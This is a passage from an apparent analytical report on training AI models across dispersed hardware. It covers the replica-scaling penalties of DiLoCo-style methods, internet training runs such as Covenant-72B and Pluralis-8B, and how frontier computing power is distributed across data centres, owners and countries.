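where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. Going from one replica to eight raises the loss by 2.4%. To make up for this, the model would need about 28% more parameters and, at a constant ratio of text to parameters, 28% more text. Training compute would have to rise by a factor of about 1.6.

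Epoch AI interprets the results similarly, estimating that training with eight replicas takes 1.5 times as much compute as training with one. It extrapolates that 10,000 replicas would need roughly 6 times as much, while the formula above gives nearly 9 times. On these figures, 10,000 replicas would achieve as much as a single cluster with between a ninth and a sixth of their total compute. This loss would be large, but it wouldn't make training impossible.

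But going from eight replicas to 10,000 is a very long extrapolation. The formula assumes the same percentage penalty at every model size, whereas the measured penalty shrank as models grew. By the same conversion, splitting a run among eight replicas multiplied the compute needed by 2.2 at 35 million parameters and by only 1.3 at 2.4 billion, so the formula may overstate the penalty for large models. But Charles and colleagues tried several types of formula, and in the one that best predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter results, the penalty grows exponentially with the number of replicas. Nobody could sensibly extend that formula to thousands of replicas, and the team leave finding the right one as an open problem.

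### Tests with up to 96 replicas

Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, tested larger numbers of replicas directly. They trained a 512-million-parameter model with up to 96 replicas, 30 local steps and a fixed total batch. With AdamW, the loss was 1.7% higher than under data parallelism with eight replicas and 12% higher with 96. The eight-replica result matches what Charles and colleagues found for a model of about that size. The loss rose by about 10% from eight to 96 replicas, whereas the formula predicts a rise of 3%.

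The two experiments set batch size differently. Charles and colleagues chose the best batch size for each number of replicas, and the best total batch was about twice as large with eight replicas as with one. Belilovsky and colleagues kept the total fixed, so each of the 96 replicas had only about 21,000 tokens per step. Larger batches might have reduced the penalty at 96 replicas, but a mild penalty at eight still doesn't guarantee a mild one at 96.

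Changing the optimiser used inside the replicas reduced the penalty considerably. With an optimiser called SPlus, the loss with 96 replicas was only 2.1% higher than with data parallelism. This slightly understates the penalty, because SPlus did worse than some other optimisers under data parallelism. The loss was 3.9% higher than in the best data-parallel run, which used an optimiser called SOAP.

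Belilovsky and colleagues also looked at what causes the penalty. With 64 replicas of a smaller model, AdamW's loss was about 10% higher than under data parallelism even when the replicas synchronised at every step, and 11% higher when they synchronised every 30 steps. Most of the penalty therefore came from dividing the batch among many replicas rather than from synchronising less often.

AdamW adjusts the size of each parameter's change according to how large its recent gradients have been. In data parallelism, the replicas average their gradients before making this adjustment. In DiLoCo, each replica adjusts its own gradient, which is noisier because it comes from less text. The noise distorts the adjustment, and averaging the results doesn't undo the distortion. SPlus finds combinations of parameters whose errors are roughly independent and uses only the direction of each change, so it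 doesn't have to estimate sizes from so little text.

Decoupled DiLoCo reports a related effect. Updates from different replicas point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when averaged. The average of M updates is shorter than a single update by a factor of about √M, or four with 16 replicas. Averaging the lengths and directions separately restored the length. With 16 replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6, still below the 37.6 reached with eight replicas.

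Researchers are still working on these drawbacks. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adapts the timing of synchronisation, *LACCO* (2026) overlaps communication with computing, and *SPICE* (2026) has replicas exchange selected parameters instead of all synchronising together. *DistP* (2026) covers how to transfer settings from small models to large ones. Developers need this because they can't tune a frontier run by trial and error.

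The number of replicas affects the two kinds of dispersed training differently. A company with two dozen sites can treat each site as one replica, but thousands of volunteers would need thousands of replicas unless groups of them shared a replica across their machines.

### Compressing what pipeline stages exchange

Pipeline parallelism lets volunteers combine machines in this way, but the traffic between stages is an obstacle. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research, a company that develops ways to train models over the internet, reduces this traffic about a hundredfold.

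Error feedback helps little between pipeline stages. It lets a replica send what it left out of one update in a later round, but a pipeline stage sends its results for a given text only once, and every later stage works with any distortion in them.

Pluralis instead changes the model itself. Its design, called a subspace network, confines the results passed between stages to a small part of the space they could otherwise occupy. Suppose a stage produces 4,000 numbers for each token, but all of them are always fixed combinations of the same 40. If the next machine has the combinations, the first machine can send only the 40 numbers, and the next can reconstruct all 4,000. The corrections sent during the backward pass can be shortened in the same way.

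Avraham and colleagues put the uncompressed traffic at hundreds of megabits for each microbatch, a small slice of the batch. An internet connection running at hundreds of megabits per second would take around a second to send that. Compression cuts this to around a hundredth of a second, less than the latency of most long-distance connections. The system therefore has to work on several microbatches at once to keep the chips busy.

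Machines that hold the same stage must keep their copies of its parameters consistent. They take local steps and average a small, fixed fraction of the parameters at a time, in the background. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, training tolerated machine speeds that differed up to tenfold. Training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, but recovered once the system removed the failing machines.

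Restricting what stages can exchange might limit what a model can learn. Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way, and its final loss was close to that of a centrally trained model, but a larger model could need its stages to exchange more varied information. DiLoCo avoids this risk because it doesn't change the model's design.

### Performance after fine-tuning

Two models with the same loss can differ in how well they answer questions or write code, especially after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) tested this with nanochat, a small open-source system for building a chatbot cheaply. After fine-tuning, the model pre-trained with a version of DiLoCo did worse on benchmarks than one trained with data parallelism.

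The Decoupled DiLoCo team dispute that this is a general problem. They point out that the nanochat model was already behind before fine-tuning, and they conclude that fine-tuning doesn't close a gap that pre-training has left. They gave their own 5-billion-parameter models the same fine-tuning and compared the scores:

| Pre-training | Knowledge | Multilingual | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
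| Data parallelism | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

The results are less reassuring than the team suggests, though they don't show a general decline. Both Decoupled DiLoCo models lost about 3 points on knowledge and gained in mathematics. But their mathematics scores differ by almost 7 points, so a single run per method is weak evidence about differences of this size. The models are also weak by current standards. The nanochat result is still a good reason to test dispersed training on more than loss.

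### How far the controlled tests reach

In a controlled test, researchers train comparable models with and without a method that reduces communication. The table shows the largest model size and the largest number of replicas in each of four sets of such tests.

| Tests | Largest model | Most replicas |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 400 million parameters, 8 replicas | 64, with 150 million parameters |
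| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion parameters, 4 replicas | 8, with 2.4 billion parameters |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion parameters, 8 replicas | 16, with 2 billion parameters |
| Belilovsky and colleagues | 512 million parameters, 96 replicas | 96, with 512 million parameters |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the Decoupled DiLoCo run with 5 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is the most compute used in any of these comparisons, but by Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 used about 17,000 times as much. Runs over the internet have trained larger models, including Covenant-72B, but Lidin and colleagues could compare Covenant-72B only with models that other developers had trained on different data.

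The tests also increased either the size of the model or the number of replicas, never both. Researchers have tried as many replicas as a company would use to train a frontier model at 23 sites, but only with models a tiny fraction of the size. Thousands of replicas would be far more than researchers have tested, even with a small model.

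## Training runs carried out over the public internet

Several organisations have trained models over ordinary internet connections, and some of these models are far larger than those in the controlled tests. The largest, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters and was trained with about 17 replicas. Nobody trained a matching model in one cluster, so it is harder than in the controlled tests to tell how much was lost by dispersing the run.

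The table lists the four main pre-training runs. Their training compute is calculated at six operations per parameter per token. The last column compares it with the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4 in 2025.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 |
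| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 |

Frontier developers have probably used more compute since Grok 4, so the real gaps are likely wider.

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each, and approved every participant in advance. Each machine held a full copy of the model and took 100 local steps between synchronisations, which lasted about 38 minutes. Synchronising then took about 8.3 minutes, so the machines spent about 82% of their time computing. If they had synchronised at every step, that share would have been about 4%.

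These timings are plausible. The machines rounded each change to 8 bits, so a full set of changes came to 80 gigabits. Sending that out and getting the combined result back within 8.3 minutes requires a connection of roughly 300 Mbps, which a small data centre would easily have.

INTELLECT-1 was a mediocre model. Lidin and colleagues ran it on seven standard tests, and it scored below Meta's Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model trained on a cluster, on all of them. Llama 2 7B had used about 40% more compute, which explains some of the difference. Epoch AI's comparison is more favorable. Using Prime Intellect's own results, it estimated that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute.

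Consilience 40B did much worse than INTELLECT-1, scoring lower on all seven tests despite using nearly five times as much compute. Nous Research, another company that develops internet training, trained it with approved participants and a method that synchronises at every step but sends only the most important changes. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, a broad exam with four answer choices per question, which is about what guessing would give.

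Slow links may not have caused these weak results. Nous also trained the model on computer code and on text in many languages, which these English tests hardly measure. Lidin and colleagues describe the project as ongoing, so they may not have tested its final model. Still, Consilience shows that a run can keep going over the internet for a trillion tokens without producing a good model.

### How Covenant-72B worked

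The company Covenant AI, working with researchers at the Canadian institute Mila, reported the largest of these runs in March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without permission. The method requires each participant to hold a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a copy of a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.15 terabytes, and eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Each participant also had to keep a record of the changes it hadn't sent, which Covenant's software moved out of the chips' memory whenever they were training.

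Each peer uploaded its compressed changes to storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded them from there, so the peers never connected to each other directly. Anyone with the hardware could join the run, but every exchange depended on Cloudflare's servers.

Prime Intellect had approved its participants, but Covenant accepted strangers, who might send useless changes or copy another peer's to collect the reward that the Bittensor blockchain network paid for taking part. Covenant used a program called Gauntlet to guard against this. In each round, Gauntlet applied a sample of the submissions to the model and measured whether they improved its predictions on a small amount of text. It also gave each peer its own text to train on. If a peer's changes improved predictions on random text more than on its assigned text, the peer had probably not done the assigned training,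 and Gauntlet gave it a negative score. Gauntlet also scaled down unusually large submissions so that no single peer could dominate the average.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted changes in each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different peers contributed. The surplus was intended to let Gauntlet replace peers that dropped out.

Covenant's engineers still had to intervene during the run. Fewer peers took part than planned, so the engineers lengthened the schedule that gradually reduces the size of each training step. When progress stalled late in the run, they cut the size of the shared update by 35%, which helped.

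The peers took 30 local steps in a fixed 20-minute window and then exchanged their changes. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, which gives a compute utilisation of about 94.5%. At that pace, training on the 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken about 5,500 rounds, or roughly 80 days without interruptions.

This utilisation figure counts the whole 20-minute window as computing time, even if a peer finished early and waited. A stricter measure compares the chips' actual arithmetic speed with their rated speed. Each peer processed 11.8 million tokens per window, or about 5.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, which is a little under a quarter of a B200's rating. That is respectable next to the 30% Epoch AI assumed for its hypothetical network of 23 data centres.

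With the same settings, the entire run's speed works out to about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 13 times as much. Estimates of such networks' capacity therefore need to be checked against their actual training runs.

### The 70-second exchange

The reported 70 seconds does not fit the link speeds in the paper. Lidin and colleagues assume that each peer uploads at no more than 110 Mbps and downloads at no more than 500 Mbps. At 896 bits for each block of 4,096 parameters, one peer's message comes to

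72 billion ÷ 4,096 × 896 bits ≈ 15.8 gigabits.

Uploading that at 110 Mbps takes 143 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. Even with a perfect code for the positions of the values, which Covenant did not use, the upload would still take 96 seconds.

Downloading takes longer still. In a round with 20 contributors, each peer has to fetch 19 messages:

19 × 15.8 gigabits ÷ 500 Mbps ≈ 10 minutes.

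With the average of 16.9 contributors, it would be over eight minutes. At the stated speeds, utilisation in a full round would be between 62% and 67%, depending on how much uploading and downloading overlapped.

An earlier test that Lidin and colleagues cite for comparison has the same problem. It used 15 peers with the same link speeds to train an 8-billion-parameter model, and the reported exchange time was 12 seconds. If the peers compressed their changes in the same way, uploading would have taken 16 seconds and downloading 49 seconds.

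The speeds may have been meant in megabytes rather than megabits per second, which would make them eight times higher. Downloading 19 messages would then take 75 seconds and uploading one would take 18, so an average of 70 seconds would be about right. This is a guess, but peers with racks of B200s could well have had such connections.

Even at the stated speeds, Covenant could have trained the model in about four months instead of 80 days. But the discrepancy matters to an overseer because a 500 Mbps connection is available in many homes and offices, while 4 Gbps is more typical of a data centre. The 94.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that a model of this size can train efficiently over a 500 Mbps connection.

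### Comparing Covenant-72B with older models

Lidin and colleagues compared their model with the models from the two earlier internet runs and with three that other developers had trained in clusters. The scores are percentages of correct answers. The last column averages all seven tests, including four that the table leaves out.

| Model | Trained in | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Average of seven |
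|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 57.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Cluster | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 61.3 |
| LLM360 K2 | Cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | Cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 71.3 |

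Covenant-72B matched K2 with slightly less compute and came close to Llama 2 70B with a little over half of Llama's compute. It did best on MMLU and science questions, and worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text.

This is an achievement for an internet run, but the comparison favors Covenant because Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become much better at selecting training text. Covenant was trained on DCLM, a 2024 collection of filtered web text. Its training ended with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, over a quarter of which was instructions and answers. Lidin and colleagues found that this final stage improved scores on the harder tests and slightly lowered some on the easier ones.

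Lidin and colleagues suggest that the model trailed on HellaSwag because of differences in data and training recipes, not the slow links. That may be right, but the same differences could also explain why it led on MMLU. Training a model on the same text in one cluster would show whether the slow links affected the results. Lidin and colleagues mention small experiments of this kind in which their method outperformed ordinary training on some tests, but nobody has made the comparison at 72 billion parameters.

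They also fine-tuned Covenant-72B into a chatbot, separately from the training run over the internet. The chatbot followed instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and Llama 2 70B. On school-level mathematics problems it scored 63.9%, compared with 52.2% for Llama 2 70B and 79.0% for K2. Clark (2026), in his AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

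Marin, an open project with ten full-time staff, provides a more current comparison. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a training run that the project began in August 2026 by conventional means rather than over the internet. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens. This requires about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B used. A small team outside the leading companies can therefore train a considerably larger model than Covenant-72B conventionally, but even this run uses only about 1/200 of the compute used for Grok 4.

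Marin also illustrates why equal compute doesn't mean equal results. Hall reports that one of its earlier mixture-of-experts models trained 3.6 times faster than the project's dense design would have, and 6.7 times faster in theory. All four internet runs trained dense models, so comparing FLOP alone probably understates how far behind they are. They might catch up somewhat by switching to mixture-of-experts models, but a full replica of such a model needs more memory for the same amount of arithmetic. At 16 bytes per parameter, a replica of Marin's model would take 8.6 terabytes, nearly six times the memory a Covenant peer had.

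### Pluralis-8B and consumer chips

Pluralis-8B used the least compute of the four runs but came closest to pooling hardware that ordinary people own. Pluralis Research trained it between 14 May and 23 June 2026. None of the machines could have held the model alone, because training it takes about 138 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter and the contributors' chips had between 24 and 96. Pluralis therefore divided the model's 32 layers into seven pipeline stages and gave each machine one stage.

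Avraham and colleagues say they excluded more powerful chips to make the test as hard as possible. Of the 330 contributor machines, 55% had one of Nvidia's two top gaming chips, the RTX 4090 and 5090. Another 23% had workstation chips, and 22% had the L40S, a data-centre chip. Every machine needed a download speed of at least 200 Mbps and a latency of at most 80 milliseconds. The medians were 703 Mbps and 28 milliseconds.

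Many of these machines were probably owned or rented servers rather than home computers, since half of them had more than about 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming PC. During the run, the L40S also rose from 29% to 35% of the machines connected at any one time and overtook the RTX 4090 as the most common chip.

The headline figure of 330 contributors also overstates how many worked together, because Pluralis admitted about 60 at a time. Of the 612 internet addresses that requested to join, 404 never got in.

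Pluralis contributed much of the computing itself. It ran the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps alone. After that, only Pluralis ran the first and last stages, using 24 machines, and it placed four more machines in each of the five middle stages. The 24 machines were rated at about 12,100 trillion operations per second in total, or 504 trillion each. If its 20 machines in the middle stages were the same type, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the run's rated computing power.

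Outside contributors made the run less stable, but the system handled this well. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Around step 40,000, a large group left at once, which briefly made the model's predictions worse, but they recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Adjusted for the chips' rated speed, that is 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves with a similar model. During the fastest part of the run, chips were busy 54% of the time on average, but only 42–50% in the middle stages, where the contributors' chips were. The run's chips, mostly gaming and workstation models, did arithmetic at 24% of their rated maximum speed, about the same as Covenant's B200s, which are among the best data-centre chips.

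The last stage limited the speed of the whole pipeline because it had the most work to do. Pluralis could have added machines there but chose not to. The stage already had 16 replicas, and Avraham and colleagues expected that adding more would make the replicas drift apart and slow learning by more than the extra speed would make up for. The penalty for additional replicas seen in controlled tests thus also limited a real run, at only 16 replicas in a stage.

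The model's quality is hard to judge. Its loss nearly matched that of a cluster-trained model, but the cluster-trained model used the same compressed design and partial averaging, and Avraham and colleagues stopped training that model after 27,000 steps. The comparison shows that unreliable machines and connections did little harm, but not how much the compression reduced the model's quality.

Pluralis is developing an approach in which no participant ever holds the whole model, so nobody can take it and use it on their own. In this run, however, Pluralis did hold the whole model, because it had machines in every stage and saved copies of the model as it trained.

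### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than pre-training because most of the machines never exchange gradients. In the version developers use to teach reasoning, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program scores them. The developer then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Any machine that can run the model can generate attempts and send them as text to a central group of chips, which makes the adjustments.

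Ordinary internet connections can handle the traffic. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in a hundredth of a second. Sending the updated model back out takes much longer. A model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each is 512 gigabits, which takes 17 minutes to send at 500 Mbps.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines keep generating attempts with a slightly old model, often two to five updates behind, while the new one downloads. These attempts are still useful because the model changes little in a few updates. If a machine goes offline, the run loses only that machine's unfinished attempts.

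Generating attempts also takes less memory than training, because the machine doesn't have to store gradients or optimiser states. The same 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes to run, which fits on one H100, but about 512 gigabytes to train. A model as large as DeepSeek-V3, though, would need 671 gigabytes even at 8 bits per parameter, so a participant would need nine H100s or have to share the work with others. Prime Intellect tried such sharing in its SYNTHETIC-2 project, which used a pipeline over the internet to generate training data.

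Epoch AI notes that generation also takes more chip-hours than the update. Generation requires less arithmetic per token, but it takes longer because the model writes one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory for each one.

INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained in 2025, used an even larger share of its compute to generate attempts at problems. When all the attempts at a problem scored the same, comparing them taught the model nothing, so the system discarded them and generated more. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model, so about 80% of the work could be done almost anywhere. More than 800 machines took part, far more than in any of the pre-training runs.

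Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was already a strong reasoning model thanks to Alibaba's own reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 improved on it only slightly in Prime Intellect's own tests, so most of its ability came from Alibaba's training. The run is therefore better evidence that scattered machines can supply usable attempts for training than that they can make a model much more capable.

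Prime Intellect kept the asynchronous method for INTELLECT-3, a larger project, but ran it in a conventional cluster. Epoch AI thinks the project's success could help make larger internet runs possible, since the software would be much the same. That is reasonable, but Prime Intellect's choice also suggests that even a company committed to internet training may prefer a cluster when it can get one.

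Reinforcement learning over the internet could matter for oversight sooner than pre-training does. A developer could run the model updates at a modest central site and spread the rest of the work over rented machines. But it would first need a capable pre-trained model, which it or someone else would have to train.

### Plans and tests since the spring of 2026

The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI, the group behind Covenant-72B, left its network, Bittensor, soon after publishing its results. Its founder, Sam Dare, complained that a single party had control over the network, despite promises that none would.

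According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a successor team committed to a much larger run, training a trillion-parameter model on the same basic architecture starting in May 2026. The announcement is weak evidence that such a run is feasible, and the memory and transfer times required count against it. A full replica would take 16 terabytes of memory, so each peer would need more than 80 B200s instead of eight. With Covenant's compression and stated link speeds, uploading one message would take 33 minutes, and downloading 19 others would take over two hours.

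Academic tests remain small. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) connected machines at several universities and trained GPT-2 Medium, a design from 2019, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Training was stable, but they think the problems of training across many institutions remain unsolved at the scale needed.

Some of those problems have little to do with bandwidth. University firewalls often block incoming connections, so Luo and colleagues had every site connect outwards to a cloud server. Sites also have different chips and software, and each site's administrators update the software on their own schedule. Older chips may not support the number formats that newer ones use, and mixing formats can introduce errors that go unnoticed until training goes wrong. Covenant avoided most of these problems by requiring every peer to have the same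 class of chip, but this requirement excluded nearly all potential participants.

### Who could have taken part

In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center, which studies alternatives to concentrated AI, reported that working ones existed in every area except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. The runs so far support that assessment. They show that separately owned machines can train one model over the internet for weeks while participants join and leave, and that the resulting model can match one trained on a cluster two or three years earlier.

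These runs are weaker evidence on whether the public could pool its own hardware. INTELLECT-1 ran on H100s and Covenant-72B on B200s, and both required complete eight-chip servers. Even Pluralis-8B probably got most of its computing power from its organiser's machines. The runs also used few chips. Twenty Covenant peers with the minimum equipment had 160 chips between them, which would fill little more than two modern racks. An overseer who relies on finding large buildings would miss a run of that size even if all its chips were in one room.

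## Where frontier hardware sits and who could pool a rival amount

The 160 chips needed for a full round of Covenant-72B's training had about as much computing power as 400 Nvidia H100s. The largest AI data centre now has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. The companies that own such sites have also split training between buildings and cities, though with far more hardware than Covenant-72B used and usually with one company in charge.

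### Models that leading developers trained across several sites

Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several data centres, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kryś and colleagues say the same of Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, citing the companies' own reports, but note that the distances between the sites are not public. Epoch AI says Google trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism across several nearby buildings.

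The table separates these models from tests and plans.

| Case | Status | Distance between sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1 Ultra, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4.5 | Trained across several data centres | Not public |
| Gemini 2.5 | Trained across several buildings | Nearby |
| Nvidia, 340 billion parameters | Test | 1,000 km |
| Google DeepMind, 12 billion parameters | Research run, 2026 | Across the United States |
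| Google's campuses in Iowa and Nebraska | Planned as one cluster | About 25 to 80 km |
| Microsoft's Azure network | Announced | Several regions |

The long distances all come from tests and plans, not from released models. Nobody outside Google and OpenAI knows how far apart the sites that trained their released models were, and the distance affects whether these runs count as multi-site. Epoch AI, which tracks large data centres by satellite, generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. By that rule, Google may well have trained Gemini 2.5 at a single site.

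In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected Google to connect four campuses around Omaha into a gigawatt cluster by 2026. Three of them are about 15 miles apart and the fourth is 50 miles away. A round trip over 50 miles of fibre takes light less than a millisecond, compared with about 43 milliseconds between the American coasts, so a regional cluster avoids most of the delay of a national one.

Microsoft's plan is more ambitious. Epoch AI describes a network meant to support training across distant Azure regions, and connects the plan with Fairwater, Microsoft's large site in Wisconsin. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion, which he took as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across sites. That is enough money to build such a network, since even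 a generous estimate for the 23-site network described earlier is about $4 billion. But a cloud company also needs fibre to serve its customers, so the deals are weak evidence that anyone has trained a particular model this way.

### The largest sites and the total stock

Epoch AI measures hardware in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The table gives Epoch AI's current estimates for the five sites with the most computing power. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computers, excluding cooling.

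| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The total stock of AI chips is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Installation takes months, so perhaps 16 million of these were running. The same paper estimates that about 12 million had been sold by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which implies about 31 million by mid-2026. If growth continued at that pace, the stock had reached about 45 million by late November 2026.

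Colossus 2 therefore has 3–5% of the world's AI computing power. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest site's share below 2%, based on 300,000 of 15.7 million H100-equivalents. That was probably too low even then, since Epoch AI later estimated that New Carlisle alone had about 500,000 by the end of the year, or around 3% of the chips then running. The largest site's share has therefore risen somewhat or stayed about the same. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold a year and a little faster than growth in the world total.

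All these estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its figures a margin of about 1.5-fold either way, leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips. Nearly all public figures on the subject come from Epoch AI, so there is little independent data to check them against.

### Owners, renters and locations

The five largest sites together hold between a tenth and a sixth of the world's AI computing power. Ownership is much more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

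A leading developer's hardware no longer fits at one site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. That was more than three times what the largest site had at the time. However, this doesn't mean that any single training run was spread over many sites. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users, and much of the rest probably went to experiments, as it did in 2024. Those experiments can run anywhere.

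The largest campuses could just about keep pace with the largest training runs if their builders finish them on time. Otherwise, a single run may soon need several sites. An earlier projection by Epoch AI had the largest run using around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, which is more than any site has today. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Wisconsin site at a planned 2,263 megawatts by 2028. With as much computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2, that site would have about 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

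Companies that train AI models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor that is now part of SpaceX. The five leading developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well under half of the total in operation. The rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems and many other uses.

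Computing power is split more unevenly by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Official records miss some of this hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. These smuggled chips are the largest known stock of AI chips whose owners have a reason to hide them, though nobody has shown that they operate as a single pool.

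### Why companies still build large campuses

A company that can put all its chips in one place avoids the extra permits, construction and points of failure that come with a network of sites. Its engineers also don't have to work across sites that run at different speeds when they save copies of the model, schedule jobs and synchronise replicas.

A campus also keeps more options open, since any training method that works across distant sites will work inside one, but the reverse isn't true. Epoch AI points out that current trends in training suit dispersed hardware, but if a new method reversed them, a company with two dozen medium-sized sites would have hardware poorly suited to that method.

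Plans for new sites reflect this preference. The data centre company Crusoe says its 1.8-gigawatt project in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. xAI kept its chips together even when the grid could not supply them soon enough. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes how the company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

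### What pushes hardware apart

Electricity is the main reason to spread hardware across sites. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that some locations could readily support one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would take some work. According to Epoch AI, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. If the record for the largest site kept growing at its recent pace, it would double almost eight times in that period.

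Smaller sites can use existing spare power capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if the centres reduced their use for about 22 hours a year, when other demand peaks. This spare capacity is scattered among many power plants, so using it means building in many places.

Utilities have their own reasons to prefer several medium-sized customers to one very large one. If an AI company went bankrupt, a utility could more easily find another buyer for 300 megawatts than for several gigawatts, and it would have spent less on new lines for the smaller customer. Even the highest-capacity American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. A customer using several gigawatts could also destabilise the grid by suddenly changing how much it used.

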